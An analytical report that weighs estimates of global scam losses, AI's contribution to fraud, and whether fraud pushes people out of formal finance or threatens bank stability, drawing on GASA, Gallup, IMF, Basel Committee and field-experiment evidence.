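GASA's *Global State of Scams* (2025) put losses at $442 billion, less than half the earlier total, based on a survey of 46,000 adults in 42 markets. GASA discarded at least the top 2% of the amounts people reported, and up to 5% in some countries. It also stopped adding an estimate for countries it hadn't surveyed. The 42 markets include the world's seven most populous countries, so leaving out the others probably explains only part of the drop. GASA urged caution in comparing the new total with older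 ones, and the drop is not evidence that fraud halved in a year.

The low end of Georgieva's range of half a trillion to a trillion roughly matches GASA's 2025 total, and the high end roughly matches its 2024 total. If she took the range from those totals, it reflects two ways of handling survey answers, and the low end is better supported.

GASA changed its method again in 2026 and estimated losses of $136.5 billion from a survey of 17,460 adults in 13 Asian markets. Its 2024 estimate, also from 13 markets, was five times as high. The new figure is about 20% above the top of UNODC's range, so most of the gap between Vitai's figure and the UN's has gone.

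### How a survey can overstate losses

A survey of a few thousand people becomes a national loss in one multiplication:

national loss = share of adults who lost money × number of adults × average loss

GASA's *Measuring What Matters* works through the example of France. Of 2,410 people surveyed, 129 had lost money to scams, which scales up to 2,901,896 adults. They lost €1,573 on average, and GASA gives the total as €4.65 billion. (The multiplication actually comes to €4.56 billion, so somebody seems to have swapped two digits.)

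Each of those 129 people represents about 22,500 French adults. If one of them had entered €100,000 by mistake, the national total would have risen by more than €2 billion, or nearly half. A survey's estimate can therefore depend heavily on whether researchers exclude the largest answers.

Besides making typing errors, victims can confuse the profits a scammer promised with the money they actually lost, according to GASA. The woman in Leeds paid in £8,200, but if the fake investment site showed her a balance of £30,000 on the day it vanished, she might well tell a pollster that she had lost £30,000.

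Wrong answers about whether someone was scammed also tend to push the total up. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 adults lost money to a scam last year. If 5% of the other 950 wrongly say they did, perhaps because they are remembering a scam from three years ago, the survey counts about 48 extra victims and nearly doubles the total. The same error rate among real victims would lead it to miss only two or three. Shame may keep many more than 5% of victims silent, but even if half of them denied being scammed, the survey would miss only 25.

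GASA's American surveys suggest that the share of people who report scam losses depends on how the questions are asked. In 2025, 22% of the adults surveyed said they had lost money. After GASA tightened its questions, 9% reported a financial or data loss, according to its *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026). A real fall that large in one year is unlikely.

Loss estimates also depend on who answers an online survey. About half of the people in GASA's 2025 survey had a university degree, and only 5% had not finished secondary school. GASA adjusted its samples for age, gender and region, but apparently not for education, and it found that highly educated people were more likely to lose money. In poorer countries, an online panel also leaves out the people who aren't online, who can't fall for online scams. The survey's results imply that Nigeria loses 11.3% of its GDP to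 scams, which is very hard to believe.

GASA's sponsors include companies that sell protection against fraud, such as the software firm Feedzai, which have an interest in high loss estimates. But GASA's revisions have lowered its totals, and it has explained them publicly. Its newest rules might even exclude too much. They leave out anyone who reports losing more than a year's household income, unless that person also reports going into debt or gives a convincing explanation. A pensioner who lost life savings worth more than a year's income would be excluded if she reported no debt and gave no explanation.

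### Two surveys that agree by accident

A second large survey, Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), estimated that scams cost Americans $68 billion in 2025. That is close to the $64.8 billion that GASA's survey from early 2025 estimated for the previous 12 months. Gallup questioned 5,173 adults it had recruited at random, mostly by telephone, rather than from people who sign up for online surveys.

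The two totals are close only because GASA found nearly four times as many victims as Gallup, with average losses about a quarter as large. GASA found that 22% of adults had lost an average of $1,087, while Gallup found that 6% had lost an average of $4,371. Definitions explain some of the difference, since GASA included stolen card details and identity theft, while Gallup counted only people who had been deceived. GASA also removed the largest losses, which lowered its average.

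Gallup's total is also uncertain, with a margin of error from $33 billion to $114 billion, because a few very large losses make up much of the money. Among all the scams people described to Gallup, including scams against others in their household, the average loss was $5,578 but the median was $500.

Still, $500 can be a lot of money. Among scam victims in households that earned less than $80,000 a year, 28% called the scam a severe financial hardship and another 30% called it a moderate one. People who had tens of thousands of dollars to lose account for most of a national total, so it is a poor measure of the harm done to people like the street-food sellers Georgieva had in mind.

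### Why complaints and bank records understate them

Police forces and consumer agencies count the losses that victims report to them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, received reports of $16 billion in losses in the 2025 fiscal year, less than a quarter of Gallup's estimate. Gallup found that victims told the FTC or federal law enforcement about only 13% of scams. Three quarters of those who told nobody thought reporting wouldn't get their money back. Canada's anti-fraud centre has estimated that it hears of only 5% to 10% of fraud and cybercrime, according to the IMF study.

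Dividing reported losses by the share of scams reported gives a total that is far too high, because people are more likely to report large losses. Gallup found that victims reported one scam in ten to the FTC, which would turn $16 billion in reported losses into $160 billion. But victims took 20% of scams of $2,000 or more to federal authorities, and only 3% of those under $125, so the missing reports are mostly small ones. In a foreword to GASA's 2025 report, a JPMorganChase executive cites an FTC estimate that Americans lose "as much as $158 billion per year". Even in the US, which has unusually good data, the figures therefore span a tenfold range, from $16 billion reported to $158 billion estimated.

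Complaints can also mislead about trends. If a government opens a hotline and advertises it, reported losses may rise while actual losses fall.

Banks and payment firms use payment records to report the fraud they know about to the financial authorities. The records show the exact amount and date, so the figures don't depend on victims' memories. Banks and payment firms also hear about more cases than the police do. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 55% of scams to a bank or other financial institution and 18% to state or local police.

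But a bank can count a payment as fraud only if it knows the payment was fraudulent. If a customer moves money to her own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and sends it to a scammer from there, her bank may see only an ordinary transfer. It sees even less if she reads a gift card code to the scammer over the phone. GASA's 2025 survey found that 11% of those who lost money had paid in cryptocurrency, 7% with gift cards and 7% in cash.

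Bank records and surveys can give very different totals. The IMF study cites official figures of €4.3 billion in fraudulent payments, including card fraud, across the 30 countries of the European Economic Area in 2022. GASA's survey estimate for France alone in 2026 is slightly higher. The two figures cover different years and kinds of fraud, but French losses would have to be extraordinary for those differences to explain the gap. The survey estimate is probably too high, and the bank records are probably too low.

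### Where losses have risen and fallen

Official figures are better for tracking whether losses rise or fall in one country, as long as the authorities keep counting the same way. The figures in this table come from the IMF study, except for the FTC's total and the entry for Australia, which comes from a Mastercard executive's foreword to GASA's 2025 report.

| Place | What officials recorded | Direction |
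|---|---|---|
| United States | FBI complaint data to 2024; $16 billion reported to the FTC in fiscal 2025 | FBI figures rose |
| Canada | C$530 million reported in 2022, then a record | Rose |
| United Kingdom | Authorised fraud, compared with 2022 | Cases up 12%, losses down 12% |
| European Economic Area | €4.3 billion in 2022; almost €2 billion in the first half of 2023 | Roughly stable |
| India | Online payment fraud in the years to March 2024 and March 2025 | Rose, then fell |
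| Singapore | S$385 million in the first half of 2024 | Had fallen by 2025 |
| Australia | Losses reported by victims | Fell |

The Reserve Bank of India counts a fraud in the year a bank reports it, which can be several years after it happened, and records the amount involved, not the final loss. Kant told the Bangkok audience that Thailand's anti-scam centre had cut victims' losses by more than 42%.

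In the United Kingdom, the number of authorised frauds rose but the total money lost to them fell, so the average loss per case dropped by about a fifth. Whether fraud increased therefore depends on whether it is measured by cases or by money lost, and someone could alarm or reassure the public by choosing which figure to quote.

The UN's figures for Asia, by contrast, show losses rising. The Straits Times' *Scam losses soar in Asia* (2026) reported that losses had more than tripled since 2023, comparing the top of the 2023 range with the top of the 2025 range. The increase is less than two and a half times if the top of the 2023 range is compared with the bottom of the 2025 range. UNODC had also added Australia and New Zealand to the area it covered. Even so, the increase is large, and it's in the region where the scam compounds are.

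Losses are not rising everywhere. In several countries they fell while language models were spreading quickly, which suggests that AI had not overwhelmed those countries' defences by then. AI may still have added to losses, because they might have fallen further without it.

### How much of it is due to AI?

Gallup tried to measure AI's part directly by asking people about a scam that had hit them or someone in their household in 2025. Of the 472 people who described one, 12% said it had included AI or a deepfake. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

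The larger problem is that victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. The woman in Leeds exchanged messages with an adviser for two weeks and had no way to see whether a person or a language model was typing. Victims are even less likely to notice the uses of AI that OpenAI found most often among scammers, such as translation. People can also mistake a fluent human caller for AI, as listeners did with real voices in experiments. On balance, 12% is probably too low, because victims can't see much of what AI does in a scam.

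Police records based on victims' accounts have the same weakness. A victim can report seeing a deepfake of a politician, but she can't know that a model picked her name out of a stolen database. Investigators who seize a gang's computers can find that out, as can the AI companies whose models the gang used, but only for the gangs they catch. According to Koroleva, UNODC documented criminals' use of generative AI, deepfakes and automated fraud, but its estimate of $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion covers all kinds of scams.

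Multiplying Gallup's 12% by its $68 billion gives about $8 billion, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the cost of AI fraud in the United States, because the 12% is a share of scams, not of money, and AI scams may be larger or smaller than average. A scam can also involve AI without depending on it. Suppose a gang defrauds 1,000 people of $1,000 each and uses AI on 300 of them. AI was involved in 30% of the losses. If the gang would have defrauded 200 of those 300 with its old scripts anyway, AI added only 100 victims, and $100,000 of the $1 million is due to it.

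To estimate that added loss, researchers need to know what would have happened without AI, and the long-run trend offers some help. The IMF study found that cases nearly tripled to around 2.5 million over a decade ending in 2022, the same increase Vitai presented at the launch. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so chatbots like it had almost no part in that increase. The study points instead to the pandemic and the growth of industrial scam centres.

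AI could have contributed more to losses in the years since then. If it caused the entire rise in UNODC's estimates between 2023 and 2025, which is an extreme assumption, it added between $51 billion and $96 billion a year, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares. AI's real contribution was probably well below this, because the compounds also took on more workers and UNODC's estimates expanded to cover a larger area. It could be higher only if losses would otherwise have fallen.

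Sellers of identity checks, such as Sumsub, report much steeper rises, but these are in attempted fraud, not losses. Some firms also forecast how large AI-driven fraud will be in a few years. These forecasts have to start from an estimate of how much fraud AI causes today, so they can't be used as evidence of that amount.

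## Does fraud drive people out of the formal financial system?

Fraud makes people trust financial firms less and sometimes makes them move their money. There is much less evidence that it sends them back to cash, as Georgieva fears. In the best-documented case, worried American investors withdrew money from their advisers and put a good part of it in the bank.

### What people stand to lose

Kant's figures for account ownership in emerging markets, up from 40% to 75% of adults in fifteen years, closely match those of the Global Findex, the World Bank's survey of how people save, borrow and pay. Its latest edition, which covers about 145,000 adults in 141 economies, found that 75% of adults in low- and middle-income economies had an account in 2024 (World Bank, 2025). The non-profit Accion, in *World Bank's Global Findex 2025 shows progress on financial inclusion*, puts the increase since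 the first survey in 2011 at 80%, which implies that about 42% of adults had an account then. Women's ownership rose from 37% to 73% over the same period, according to the World Bank's *Mobile Phone Technology Powers Saving Surge in Developing Economies* (2025).

These figures include mobile money, an account that people manage from a phone, depositing and withdrawing cash at local shops. Over the past ten years, the share of adults with a mobile-money account has grown by as much as the share with any account. The newest customers therefore tend to manage their money on the same phones that scammers call.

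The Indian vegetable sellers Kant described, who take payments by QR code, are part of this change. In low- and middle-income economies, 42% of adults made a digital payment to a shop or trader in 2024, up from 35% in 2021. But people with accounts may still handle some of their finances outside the formal system. Only about a quarter of adults in these economies borrowed from a formal lender in the past year, and another 35% relied on informal sources such as family and friends. Many people have never had formal credit, so leaving the formal system would mean giving up only payments and savings.

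### Four ways to react

Suppose a customer shows a vegetable seller a fake payment confirmation and walks off with a large order. The seller could react in at least four ways.

| Reaction | What the seller does | Is she still in the formal system? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trust | Tells an interviewer that she trusts her payment app less | Yes |
| More caution | Waits for the money to arrive before handing over the vegetables | Yes |
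| Switching | Moves to another app, or asks for cash at the stall but keeps her savings in the bank | Yes, though she may use it less |
| Leaving | Takes down the QR code, empties her account and keeps the cash at home | No |

Only the last reaction is what Georgieva meant by cash under the bed. The others can still matter, but they shouldn't count as evidence for it. Fraud-awareness campaigns try to teach caution, and if the seller changes apps, their business moves from one firm to another.

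Leaving the formal system is also risky. In CGAP's *What's Next for Financial Inclusion?*, a researcher recalls a villager who had kept his money in his hut until a flood washed it away. Everyone she spoke to in that village had bought a used phone to save with mobile money. They said they were too poor to make or receive payments, so they used their accounts only to keep money safe. People like them would give up mobile money only if they thought it riskier than floods and burglars.

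### What users say they did

Chang and colleagues report from national surveys in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda that people who had encountered a fraud attempt or lost money to one tended to trust digital financial service providers less. This supports the claim that fraud damages trust, but it doesn't show that anyone left the formal financial system.

The figure closest to Georgieva's image comes from Peru, where the financial regulator surveyed 1,007 users of digital financial services in 2025. Of these, 47% had encountered fraud or scams in the past year. According to CGAP's *Fraud in Digital Finance*, 11% of users who experienced fraud stopped using digital financial services, and 25% used them less. CGAP concludes from its data that many users do not return to these services.

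Chang and colleagues, writing for the same organisation, describe the Peruvian result differently. They report the 11% and the 25% as shares of people who had experienced any of several problems, including fraud, misuse of their data, network failures and unclear terms. Another 17% changed their phone company, agent or financial provider. The 11% would include someone who gave up on an app because it kept crashing. The rate for fraud alone could be lower, or higher because losing money is a stronger reason to quit than a dropped connection.

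The Peruvian survey was also about digital services, which are only part of the formal financial system. A customer who deletes her banking app and goes back to using a branch has stopped using digital finance, but her money is still in the bank.

Rwanda's central bank ran a similar survey of 1,043 users in October 2025. Scams reached far more people there: 84% had received a fraudulent message or call in the past year, and 15% had lost money. Yet only 28% of users said that fraud and other problems had affected how they used digital finance, and 10% had cut back. This suggests that exposure to scams is not enough to push people out, since the retreat was not larger in Rwanda. People may get used to scam messages when everybody receives them, or Rwandans may have fewer alternatives to their phones.

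### Why surveys and account records can disagree

People don't always do what they tell an interviewer they will, and many can't easily give up the account they are paid through. In low- and middle-income economies, about 75% of people who get government payments receive them directly into an account, as do half of private-sector wage earners. Surveys of current users also miss people who quit long ago.

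Account records show what customers did but not why. A customer whose payments stop may have lost trust in the service, become unemployed or lost her phone, or the bank may have closed her account after a fraud check. One firm's records also don't show whether a customer who left moved to another provider or stopped using formal finance. In their old providers' records, the 17% in Peru who changed provider would look much like people who had gone back to cash.

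Even with good records, victims may have differed from other people before the fraud. Someone who makes ten digital payments a day gives fraudsters more chances than someone who makes one a month, so victims may well use digital finance more than non-victims, even if the fraud made them cut back. The bias can also go the other way, because a person who already distrusts her provider may be quicker to call an unexplained charge fraud, which would make it look as if the fraud had caused the distrust. Losing savings to fraud also leaves a victim with a smaller balance the next month, even if he trusts the bank as much as before.

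A bank could avoid much of this problem by comparing customers who paid a scammer with similar customers who nearly did, over the year before and the year after the scam attempt. It would still need to know where money went after leaving the bank. Economists have also avoided the problem by studying people who lost nothing.

### The neighbours of Madoff's victims

In December 2008, investors learned that Bernard Madoff, a respected New York money manager, had been running a Ponzi scheme, paying old clients with new clients' money. In *Trust Busting*, Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) used the case to study fear of fraud separately from loss. They mapped where the victims lived using the bankruptcy court's client list, which came to 10,276 names after cleaning. They then looked at what happened to other residents' money in those places.

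The study compared changes in areas with many victims and areas with few, using investment advisers' regulatory filings and deposits at individual bank branches. Advisers whose clients lived in areas with more victims lost more of the money they managed. An increase of one standard deviation in victims per head (a typical difference between areas) was associated with an abnormal fall of 4.9% in money managed. Across the country, the fall came to about $363 billion, roughly twenty times the $17 billion a court ordered in restitution. The victims' own losses could explain less than 5% of the withdrawals. The rest probably came from people who hadn't been cheated but had begun to doubt their own advisers.

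Bank branches in the affected postcodes took in about 4% more deposits than they otherwise would have. Four years later, there was no sign that the investors had returned to their advisers.

The Madoff fraud came to light during a financial crisis, when many people were moving to safer investments anyway, which makes its effect harder to isolate. Florida, for example, had many Madoff victims and also a terrible housing market. Gurun and colleagues allowed for local house prices and other economic changes, compared areas with similar wealth, age and religion, and found no such effect before the fraud became public. The crisis is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although their data covered areas and firms, not individuals. "We can't track person by person to see what they did with their money," Stoffman said, according to Newswise.

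The study is strong evidence that fraud can change people's behaviour for years, even if they were never victims. But it doesn't fit well with the last step in Georgieva's argument, that fraud drives people out of the formal financial system. At least 27% of the withdrawn money went into banks, a safer part of that system. The researchers couldn't trace the rest, some of which may have been kept as cash.

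American investors could move their money into bank deposits. A trader whose only account is a mobile wallet may not have that option, and could turn to cash if she stops trusting the wallet. Bank deposits may also seem less safe when the fraud runs through bank transfers. The Madoff result therefore doesn't rule out Georgieva's forecast for poorer countries, but testing it would take evidence from those countries.

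The fear also seems to have spread by word of mouth. The effect on deposits faded within about ten miles of a branch, and withdrawals from advisers were concentrated in areas where many Jewish Americans lived, the community from which Madoff had drawn many of his clients. AI could make this more common if it lets scammers reach more towns and more kinds of people, because more people would then know a victim. But fear of these scams may spread less easily, because many victims are too ashamed to tell their families, whereas Madoff's clients appeared on a public list.

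### What happened when vendors became honest

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of comparing unlike people, but researchers can't ethically defraud participants. In *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, the economist Annan (2023) instead reduced an existing form of cheating and checked whether people used mobile money more.

The experiment took place in 130 local markets in eastern Ghana. Mobile-money vendors there are small shopkeepers who take deposits and pay out cash for a phone company, which sets the fees. Annan sent local residents to make real transactions and compared what they paid with the official price. The vendors overcharged on 22% of transactions. Customers believed the share was around 59%, according to J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*.

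Researchers told customers in some markets the official fees, gave customers in others a free number for reporting cheats, and did both in a third set. They also made sure the vendors knew. Overcharging fell by 72%. Customers reported using mobile money between 10% and 45% more, depending on the measure, and the share who saved with it rose by 7.5 percentage points. Vendors' transaction records showed a 52% rise in sales, consistent with the survey answers.

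Customers came to think better of their vendors, which suggests that trust played a part. But the total fee they paid, including the illegal extra, also fell, from about 1.7% of a transaction to 1.1%. Annan notes that demand rose about as much as one would expect from earlier experiments with taxes and subsidies on mobile money. If so, lower prices could explain most of the increase even if nobody's trust had changed.

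The villagers' behaviour before the experiment may be better evidence. They believed that vendors cheated them more often than not, and 62% distrusted dealing with them. Yet 95% of the customers used mobile money. They needed to send money to relatives and had few banks nearby, so they put up with vendors they thought dishonest. Distrust may have made them use the service less, but it hadn't driven them out.

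In a later experiment, described in Annan's *Randomized Entry* (2024), the researchers added vendors to some Ghanaian communities. This cut misconduct by half and improved service, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Increasing Mobile Money Competition Improves Services*. The researchers also ran trust games to see how far customers would rely on a vendor. Adding vendors also shortens walks and queues, so any increase in business there could have causes other than trust.

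A trial in Uganda dealt with fraud more directly. The phone company Airtel offered customers games about fraud through automated voice calls, which work on the cheapest phones. Women's World Banking reports that losses to fraud fell from 7.1% to 5.7%, and from 8.3% to 5.7% among women. Trust in Airtel and use of digital financial services both rose, despite the repeated reminders about fraud. The games may have helped simply by teaching people how the services work.

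Madoff was a regulated adviser and the Ghanaian vendors work for the phone companies, so in both cases the people who cheated customers were part of the financial industry. The scammer in Leeds only pretended to be part of it, so his victim has less reason to think worse of her bank, unless it ignored an obvious warning sign or treated her badly when she called for help.

### People who never join

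Fraud could also slow financial inclusion by deterring people who don't yet have an account, even if existing customers stay. According to Posttoday, Georgieva also said that participation in digital finance will stall if people and businesses don't believe their identities and money are protected.

In low- and middle-income countries, 22% of adults without an account distrust financial institutions and 18% worry about the safety of mobile money (26% in Central Africa), according to CGAP's *Findex 2025*. But the most common reason people give for not having an account is that they don't have enough money to need one. Distrust of a bank can also come from high fees, a past bank failure or dislike of the government, so the 22% shouldn't be attributed entirely to fraud.

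The wording of these questions makes a large difference. Accion found that 62% of women who chose not to use digital financial services mentioned fears about security. Only 10% of women who stayed away from formal banking gave fear of fraud or scams as their reason. The two questions concern different services, and only the 10% figure is specifically about fraud, because "security" can also cover a lost phone, a forgotten PIN or a husband who reads the messages.

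### Who is hit hardest

Poor households typically lose less money to a scam than richer ones, but a larger share of what they have. In Uganda, the median loss was 23% of a household's monthly income, according to CGAP. If 7% of users lost that much in a year, the average cost per user would be under 2% of one month's income, which many people might accept as the price of having an account. But one family in fourteen would lose nearly a week's income, and may have to borrow for food or sell tools it needs for work. Such a family could use formal finance less because it has nothing left to save, even if it still trusts the system.

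Global and local studies differ on whether fraud affects women more than men. The Findex found no difference worldwide in exposure to scams or in sending money to scammers. But Women's World Banking cites a survey in Côte d'Ivoire in which 16% of women and 12% of men had lost money to a scam. CGAP put losses at 5% of digital finance users in the same country, so the two surveys can't have been measuring the same thing. *Gender and Financial Misconduct* (Annan, 2021) randomly matched customers with vendors in Ghana and found that women were 89% to 96% more likely than men to suffer misconduct such as overcharging.

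Women may also react more strongly. In Senegal, they have less confidence than men in the security of mobile money, and some limit their use of it or avoid it. This may be partly because they have less control over their phones. In South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, only about a third of women who own a phone have a password on it and can change it themselves. Still, women's account ownership in low- and middle-income economies rose by 7 percentage points between 2021 and 2024, slightly more than the 6-point rise for all adults.

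Researchers told the Center for Financial Inclusion, in *Addressing Fraud and Scams for Financial Inclusion Clients*, that scammers tend to target the whole population. Age may affect the type of scam people face more than their chance of facing one. A study across Africa and South Asia, cited by Women's World Banking, found that older women were more often targets of phishing and impersonation, while younger women were more susceptible to false rewards and urgent offers. Older victims have less time to earn the money back, so they would have good reason to become very careful with what is left.

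The argument that fraud drives new users away rests more on reasoning than on data. A trader who has lost one of 5,000 digital payments to fraud still has plenty of evidence that the system usually works, while someone defrauded on her third payment has only two good ones to weigh against it. New users also make more mistakes, and probably find it harder to tell a mistake from a theft. About a quarter of mobile-money customers in sub-Saharan Africa have sent money to the wrong person, and half of them never got it back. Losing money that way could put a beginner off as much as a scam would.

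### Digital finance has grown where scams are common

Digital finance has grown in the regions with the most scams, which suggests that fraud is not driving people out in large numbers. Nearly one in five phone owners worldwide has encountered a scam, according to the Findex, and the share is close to 30% in both Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Yet between 2021 and 2024, the share of adults with a mobile-money account rose from 22% to 37% in Latin America and the Caribbean, and from 27% to 40% in sub-Saharan Africa. In Ghana, one of the world's largest mobile-money markets, nearly 8% of phone users received a scam message or call and sent money, MyJoyOnline reports.

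More people are also saving in digital accounts, which takes more confidence than receiving a payment and cashing it out the same day. The share of adults in low- and middle-income economies who saved in an account rose by 16 percentage points in three years, to 40%.

This is good evidence against a general retreat up to 2024, but it can't show that fraud does no harm. Digital payments attract fraudsters, so fraud and digital payments tend to grow together even if fraud puts some people off. *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting* (2024), which covered 12 countries, concluded that the rapid spread of digital payments after the pandemic was a key driver of scams. We can therefore learn little from comparing countries about what would have happened with less fraud.

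Growth in account ownership can also hide people leaving the formal financial system. In low- and middle-income economies, the share of adults with accounts rose from 69% to 75% between 2021 and 2024. For every 1,000 adults, that could mean 60 joined and none left, or 100 joined and 40 left. Findex data can't show which happened because each survey uses a new sample of people.

A rough calculation gives some idea of how many people could be leaving. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 2% of phone owners lost money to a scam in the past year. If 11% of them then quit, as in the Peruvian survey, about 0.2% of phone owners would leave each year, too few to notice against a 13-point rise in mobile-money ownership. But if 11% of everyone who encountered a scam quit, more than 3% of phone owners would leave each year, or about a tenth over three years. That would be a serious retreat, and the region would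 have needed an extraordinary number of new customers for ownership to rise as it did. The first estimate seems much closer to the truth, since most people who get a scam message just delete it.

The 2% may be too low. According to the World Bank's *Received scam text or call (con21)* (2025), the Findex asks whether a stranger phoned or texted in the past year asking for money. A man who bought shoes from a fake shop, or a mother who sent money to a caller with her son's cloned voice, could honestly answer no. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Global Scams on the Rise* (2025) reports that 23% of adults worldwide lost money to scams. That survey probably overstates the share, but even a third of its figure would mean that more people have a reason to leave the formal financial system than the Findex suggests.

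Some people may have left the formal financial system without closing their accounts. About 300 million adults have accounts they don't use, according to CGAP, and all of them still count as account owners. Fraud can't explain all of these cases, since many people probably opened an account to collect a single government payment and never needed it again. The count of active users can also miss people who are pulling back. The Findex includes a woman whose wages are paid into an account, because she has received a digital payment, even if she withdraws all the money in cash on payday. If she used to leave part of her wages in the account and now keeps that part at home, she has done what Georgieva fears, but the headline figures haven't changed.

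The latest Findex interviews also date from 2024, before the more automated scams that OpenAI and Anthropic found in 2026. If those scams have driven people out of the formal financial system, the effect won't show in Findex data until the next edition.

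## Could fraud threaten the stability of the whole financial system?

At its present size, fraud against customers is too small to bring down a large banking system through losses alone. A bank run is more worrying in principle, but the best evidence, from American banks after cyberattacks, shows deposits declining slowly rather than in a run. Georgieva's claim that fraud is a systemic risk is more convincing as a warning about what fraud could become than as a description of fraud today.

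A financial system is stable when it can keep handling payments, holding savings and making loans even if a bank fails or markets fall sharply. If scammers take $5,000 each from 10,000 families, many of those families will be in serious trouble, but the system can still handle everyone else's payments. Instability begins when trouble at one firm makes others unable or unwilling to do business. This happened in 2008, when banks cut their lending to each other because they couldn't tell which of them might fail next. Georgieva spoke of macroeconomic stability, which also includes growth, prices and jobs, so fraud could in theory harm it without putting any bank in difficulty.

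Fraud could threaten the financial system by eroding banks' capital, by frightening depositors into withdrawing their money all at once, or by gradually driving people away from banks, which would reduce saving and lending. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulation, covers the losses and sudden withdrawals in its discussion paper *Digital fraud and banking* (2023). The gradual decline is closer to what Georgieva described in Bangkok.

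### Losses that weaken banks

A bank's capital is the money its owners lose before its depositors lose anything. If a bank loses more than it earns, it has to draw on that capital, and if its capital runs short, it has to lend less, raise more capital or close.

The Committee gathered public data from 15 jurisdictions. For the few with enough detail, it compared recorded fraud on online payments with the total assets of the jurisdiction's banks. On average, fraud came to well below one basis point (0.01%) of assets. For a bank with $100 billion in assets, that is less than $10 million a year. If this bank earned 1% on its assets and had capital worth 6% of them, fraud would cost it less than 1% of its $1 billion profit and less than 0.2% of its $6 billion capital, even if it repaid every customer.

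This comparison probably leaves out a great many scams. The Committee had its best data on unauthorised fraud and called its assessment of other kinds incomplete. A harsher test is to take a survey estimate of everything scam victims lose and suppose that banks had to repay all of it. American banks have together earned more than $250 billion a year since 2021, and they hold over $2 trillion in capital. Gallup put Americans' scam losses in 2025 at $68 billion, so the calculation is:

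$68 billion ÷ $250 billion = 27% of a year's profit

$68 billion ÷ $2,000 billion = 3.4% of capital

The table repeats it for both ends of Gallup's margin of error.

| Scam losses in 2025 | Share of a year's profit | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion (low) | 13% | 1.7% |
| $68 billion (central) | 27% | 3.4% |
| $114 billion (high) | 46% | 5.7% |

Losing a quarter of the year's profit would anger shareholders, but the banks would still make money and their capital would be untouched. Even if banks covered all losses, those losses would have to grow almost fourfold to use up one year's profit. The test also overstates what banks could owe, because some victims pay in cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency.

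National fraud totals can hide a weak bank. Fraudsters look for banks with loose checks, and a small online bank that attracts them could lose far more relative to its capital than a big one. If it failed, its customers would suffer, but the financial system would probably cope unless other firms depended on it.

The effect on banks also depends on who bears the loss. The Committee found that banks and payment firms generally bear it in France, Hong Kong, India, Italy and Japan, often with an exception for customers who were grossly negligent or dishonest. It thought that where banks repay victims, direct losses may be a greater concern than damage to the banks' reputation.

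Banks already have to hold capital against such losses. Under the Committee's rules, the amount depends on the volume of a bank's business, multiplied by a factor that reflects its average losses over the previous ten years. If AI doubled a bank's fraud losses this year, the requirement would rise only gradually because of the ten-year average. National supervisors can set the factor at one, which removes past losses from the calculation, and losses that customers bear are never included.

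The Committee's figures run only to 2021. Among the countries it could compare, the highest rate of fraud on online transfers rose from $25 per $1 million sent in 2017 to $40 in 2021. (These rates may look low partly because the totals can include very large payments between institutions.) Online card fraud was much more common, but excluding South Africa, it fell from between $1,300 and $3,400 per $1 million in 2018 to between $1,000 and $1,800 in 2021. The fall was apparently because regulators had required stronger checks on who was paying, though those checks don't stop authorised fraud.

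On this evidence, the Committee concluded that the risk to individual banks and to financial stability "seems at the moment to be limited", and added that scarce data doesn't mean there is no risk. *Digital fraud* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, repeats that the risk is limited. But it summarises the 2023 paper and has no new measurements, so its conclusion still relies on data from before ChatGPT.

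The Committee invited comments on its paper until February 2024. The Canadian Bankers Association replied that digital fraud was among the types of fraud that had increased most sharply in Canada over the previous 24 months, and that banks were losing more money as a result. That is a reason to update the earlier figures, but losses can rise a long way from such a low base before they endanger a bank.

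### Sudden withdrawals

A bank keeps only part of its deposits on hand and lends or invests the rest, often for years. If enough depositors want their money back at once, even a bank that has lost very little can fail. Phones have made these withdrawals faster. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours in 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025). They feared the bank's losses on bonds, not fraud.

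The Basel Committee thought a notorious fraud could set off mass withdrawals if the public lost faith in banks generally. It was most concerned about fraudsters who take control of a bank's own mail server, website or social media accounts and use them to sell a fake product. Customers could hardly be blamed for believing a message that really came from their bank. In theory, both the bank's losses and the damage to confidence in other banks could be significant.

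The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) comes closest to measuring this risk. It used data on American banks from 2014 to 2022 to estimate how deposits changed in the two years after a cyberattack, allowing for the business cycle and lasting differences between banks. Deposits at smaller banks had fallen by about 5% on average some six quarters after an attack, both among households and among companies and other institutions. The outflow across all banks was modest, and the IMF knew of no significant run caused by a cyberattack.

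A bank that loses 5% of its deposits over 18 months has time to offer better interest rates, borrow, or sell assets at a fair price. The IMF also calculated the effect of a far larger outflow on about 80 of the world's large banks. Regulators require such banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to get through 30 days of heavy withdrawals. About 60% of the banks would fall below that requirement if households withdrew a quarter of their deposits, and about 20% would if institutions withdrew a quarter of their unsecured deposits. A bank can fall below the requirement without going bankrupt, but the shortfall would alarm its remaining depositors.

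It is hard to tell how much of the 5% is due to fraud. According to the IMF's *Cyber Risk* (2024), a technical annex to the report, the attacks included extortion, stolen data and disrupted networks, but also phishing, identity fraud and card skimming. Depositors may have reacted only to break-ins that made the bank look careless. Some of the banks may also have been getting worse in other ways, which would have weakened their security and driven customers away. And savers who leave a small bank may move their money to a larger one, so that it stays in the financial system.

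Lies can start a bank run without any theft, and spreading them doesn't require a language model. On 27 June 2014, households rushed to withdraw money from First Investment Bank, Bulgaria's largest domestic bank, after false emails and social media rumours suggested that it was short of cash. The IMF reports that the bank lost 10% of its retail deposits.

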